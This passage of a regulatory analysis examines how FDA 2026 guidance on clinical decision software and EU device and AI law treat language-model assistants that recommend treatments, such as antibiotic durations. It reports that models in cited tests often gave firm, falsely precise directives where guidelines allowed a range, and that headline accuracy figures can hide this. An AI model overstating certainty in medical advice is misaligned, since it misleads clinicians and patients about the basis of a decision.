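| General method and the data behind it | A language model selects a recommendation from the society's 2026 guideline; link to the passage and its trials |
| Results of validation studies, including groups in which performance is untested or varies | Results on settled and open questions; not tested on questions about pregnant patients |
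| What is known and unknown about this patient | No fever for two days; immune status not recorded |

The last row is the most useful for reporting uncertainty. The FDA wants the output to flag missing, corrupted or unexpected data, so a doctor would see that the patient's immune status is missing before accepting the range. This covers reducible uncertainty well.

The guidance calls for a description of the quality and robustness of the studies, but not for the strength of a recommendation, the certainty of its evidence or the model's confidence in a particular answer. In one example about chemotherapy drugs, the software summarises each study's strength, including the number of patients and whether researchers assigned treatments at random. A GRADE rating with a short reason would seem to serve the same purpose.

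Offering several options does not satisfy the fourth criterion by itself. For example, the FDA considers software that gives doctors a prioritised list of depression treatments to be a device, because it doesn't provide the full study reports or identify which studies best match the patient. An assistant could likewise report "5 to 7 days" correctly and still fail the criterion if the doctor can't see where the range came from.

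The agency also warns against information overload and advises developers to put the details most relevant to the decision first and make more available as needed. A reply of a few lines with a link to the guideline passage fits this advice. Gonzalez and Newberger welcome the change because the disclosures in the 2022 guidance had seemed virtually impossible to make.

The official at the FDA town hall said that a language model can meet the criterion if it sufficiently enables independent review. The guideline text is a better basis for that review than the model's own explanation, although Chanda and colleagues' study of dermatologists suggests that a citation alone doesn't guarantee a careful check. The FDA says some developers may need usability testing, but it doesn't specifically recommend how to do it.

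Software for urgent decisions fails the fourth criterion however well it reports uncertainty, because the doctor has too little time to review the basis for its recommendation. The FDA sets no cut-off in hours for what counts as urgent. Ranji, in *Analyzing This Week's Federal Healthcare AI Announcements*, notes that choosing an antibiotic in hospital can be urgent. The same assistant might therefore be exempt when it advises on a stable patient at home but count as a device when it advises on suspected sepsis.

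### Replies to patients

Software that gives recommendations to patients or caregivers is a device, because the exemption's third criterion covers only recommendations to health professionals. The clinician's version of the pneumonia answer could therefore qualify, but the patient's version could not, even if it stated the full range and every doubt.

Other FDA policies may spare some patient software from regulation. In the 2022 webinar, an FDA official mentioned tools that help people manage a condition without suggesting specific treatments. "Follow your prescription and ask before you stop early" fits that description better than "stop on day 5", but it is unclear whether a reply that also quotes a guideline's range would qualify. Covington notes that the 2026 guidance contains no new policy on health chatbots or symptom checkers.

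The agency may also choose not to act. Shortly after the January guidance, Ranji wrote that the agency had not yet sought to regulate Doctronic, a chatbot that offers diagnostic guidance and was about to start refilling prescriptions in a Utah pilot.

### Artificial choices and unwarranted answers

Critics of the 2022 rule objected that it made developers invent alternatives. Frier Levitt, another US law firm, says they complained of "artificial choice" where guidelines pointed to a single best option. Covington adds that developers struggled to satisfy the FDA while following established clinical practice.

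This criticism is largely right. The old rule encouraged needless hedging on settled questions, such as how long the Australian teenager needs preventive antibiotics after rheumatic fever. But the rule was not quite as strict as its critics implied, because the FDA accepted some firm outputs under it, such as a warning not to give certain beta-blockers to a patient with asthma.

Other commentators worry about the new rule. *FDA loosens AI oversight* (KevinMD, 2026) points out that developers now decide when a single recommendation is justified, and that commercial pressure could lead them to interpret the condition aggressively. Goodman and Morgan (2026), in *After FDA's pivot on clinical AI, we need AI safety research*, argue that AI is poor at expressing uncertainty, and that developers can train models to be more cautious but may have little incentive to do so without pressure from regulators.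 These predictions date from the weeks after the change, and neither article gives data on how products have behaved since.

In principle, the 2026 policy fits honest reporting better than the 2022 rule did. It allows a single answer where only one is appropriate and favours a list where several are. The FDA describes software that presents either one diagnosis or several, depending on the case. The weakness is in telling these cases apart, since the models in Epstein's test usually gave a directive even where the guideline had none. If a developer lets the model determine when only one option is appropriate, the software would probably give many single answers that the policy does not cover, and the FDA would not necessarily review them before doctors did.

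### Accuracy and limitations under EU law

The European Union has no matching exemption for software that offers doctors a list. Its Medical Device Regulation puts software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment in class IIa or higher, so an outside body must assess it. That applies whether the software recommends one duration or three. The instructions for use must state the intended patients and users, the device's performance, and any contraindications and remaining risks. Manufacturers of diagnostic and measuring devices must also state the limits of those devices' accuracy.

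The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, which include AI medical devices that need outside assessment. Under Article 13, the instructions must give the system's level of accuracy, the metrics used to measure it and the foreseeable circumstances that could change it. Where appropriate, they must also describe performance for specific groups of people and help users interpret the output. Article 14 requires the system to be designed so that the people overseeing it can understand its limitations and stay aware of automation bias.

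These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that an amendment postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices. The Medical Device Regulation applies in the meantime.

Both EU laws mainly require information about the product as a whole, so a manufacturer could disclose its accuracy correctly and still sell a system that gives falsely precise answers. In the invented hospital test, 93.5% of replies from the model that was always firm passed on content, but it never gave a full range. Reporting only the 93.5% would hide that fault, while also reporting the share of question pairs passed, which was zero for that model, would reveal it.
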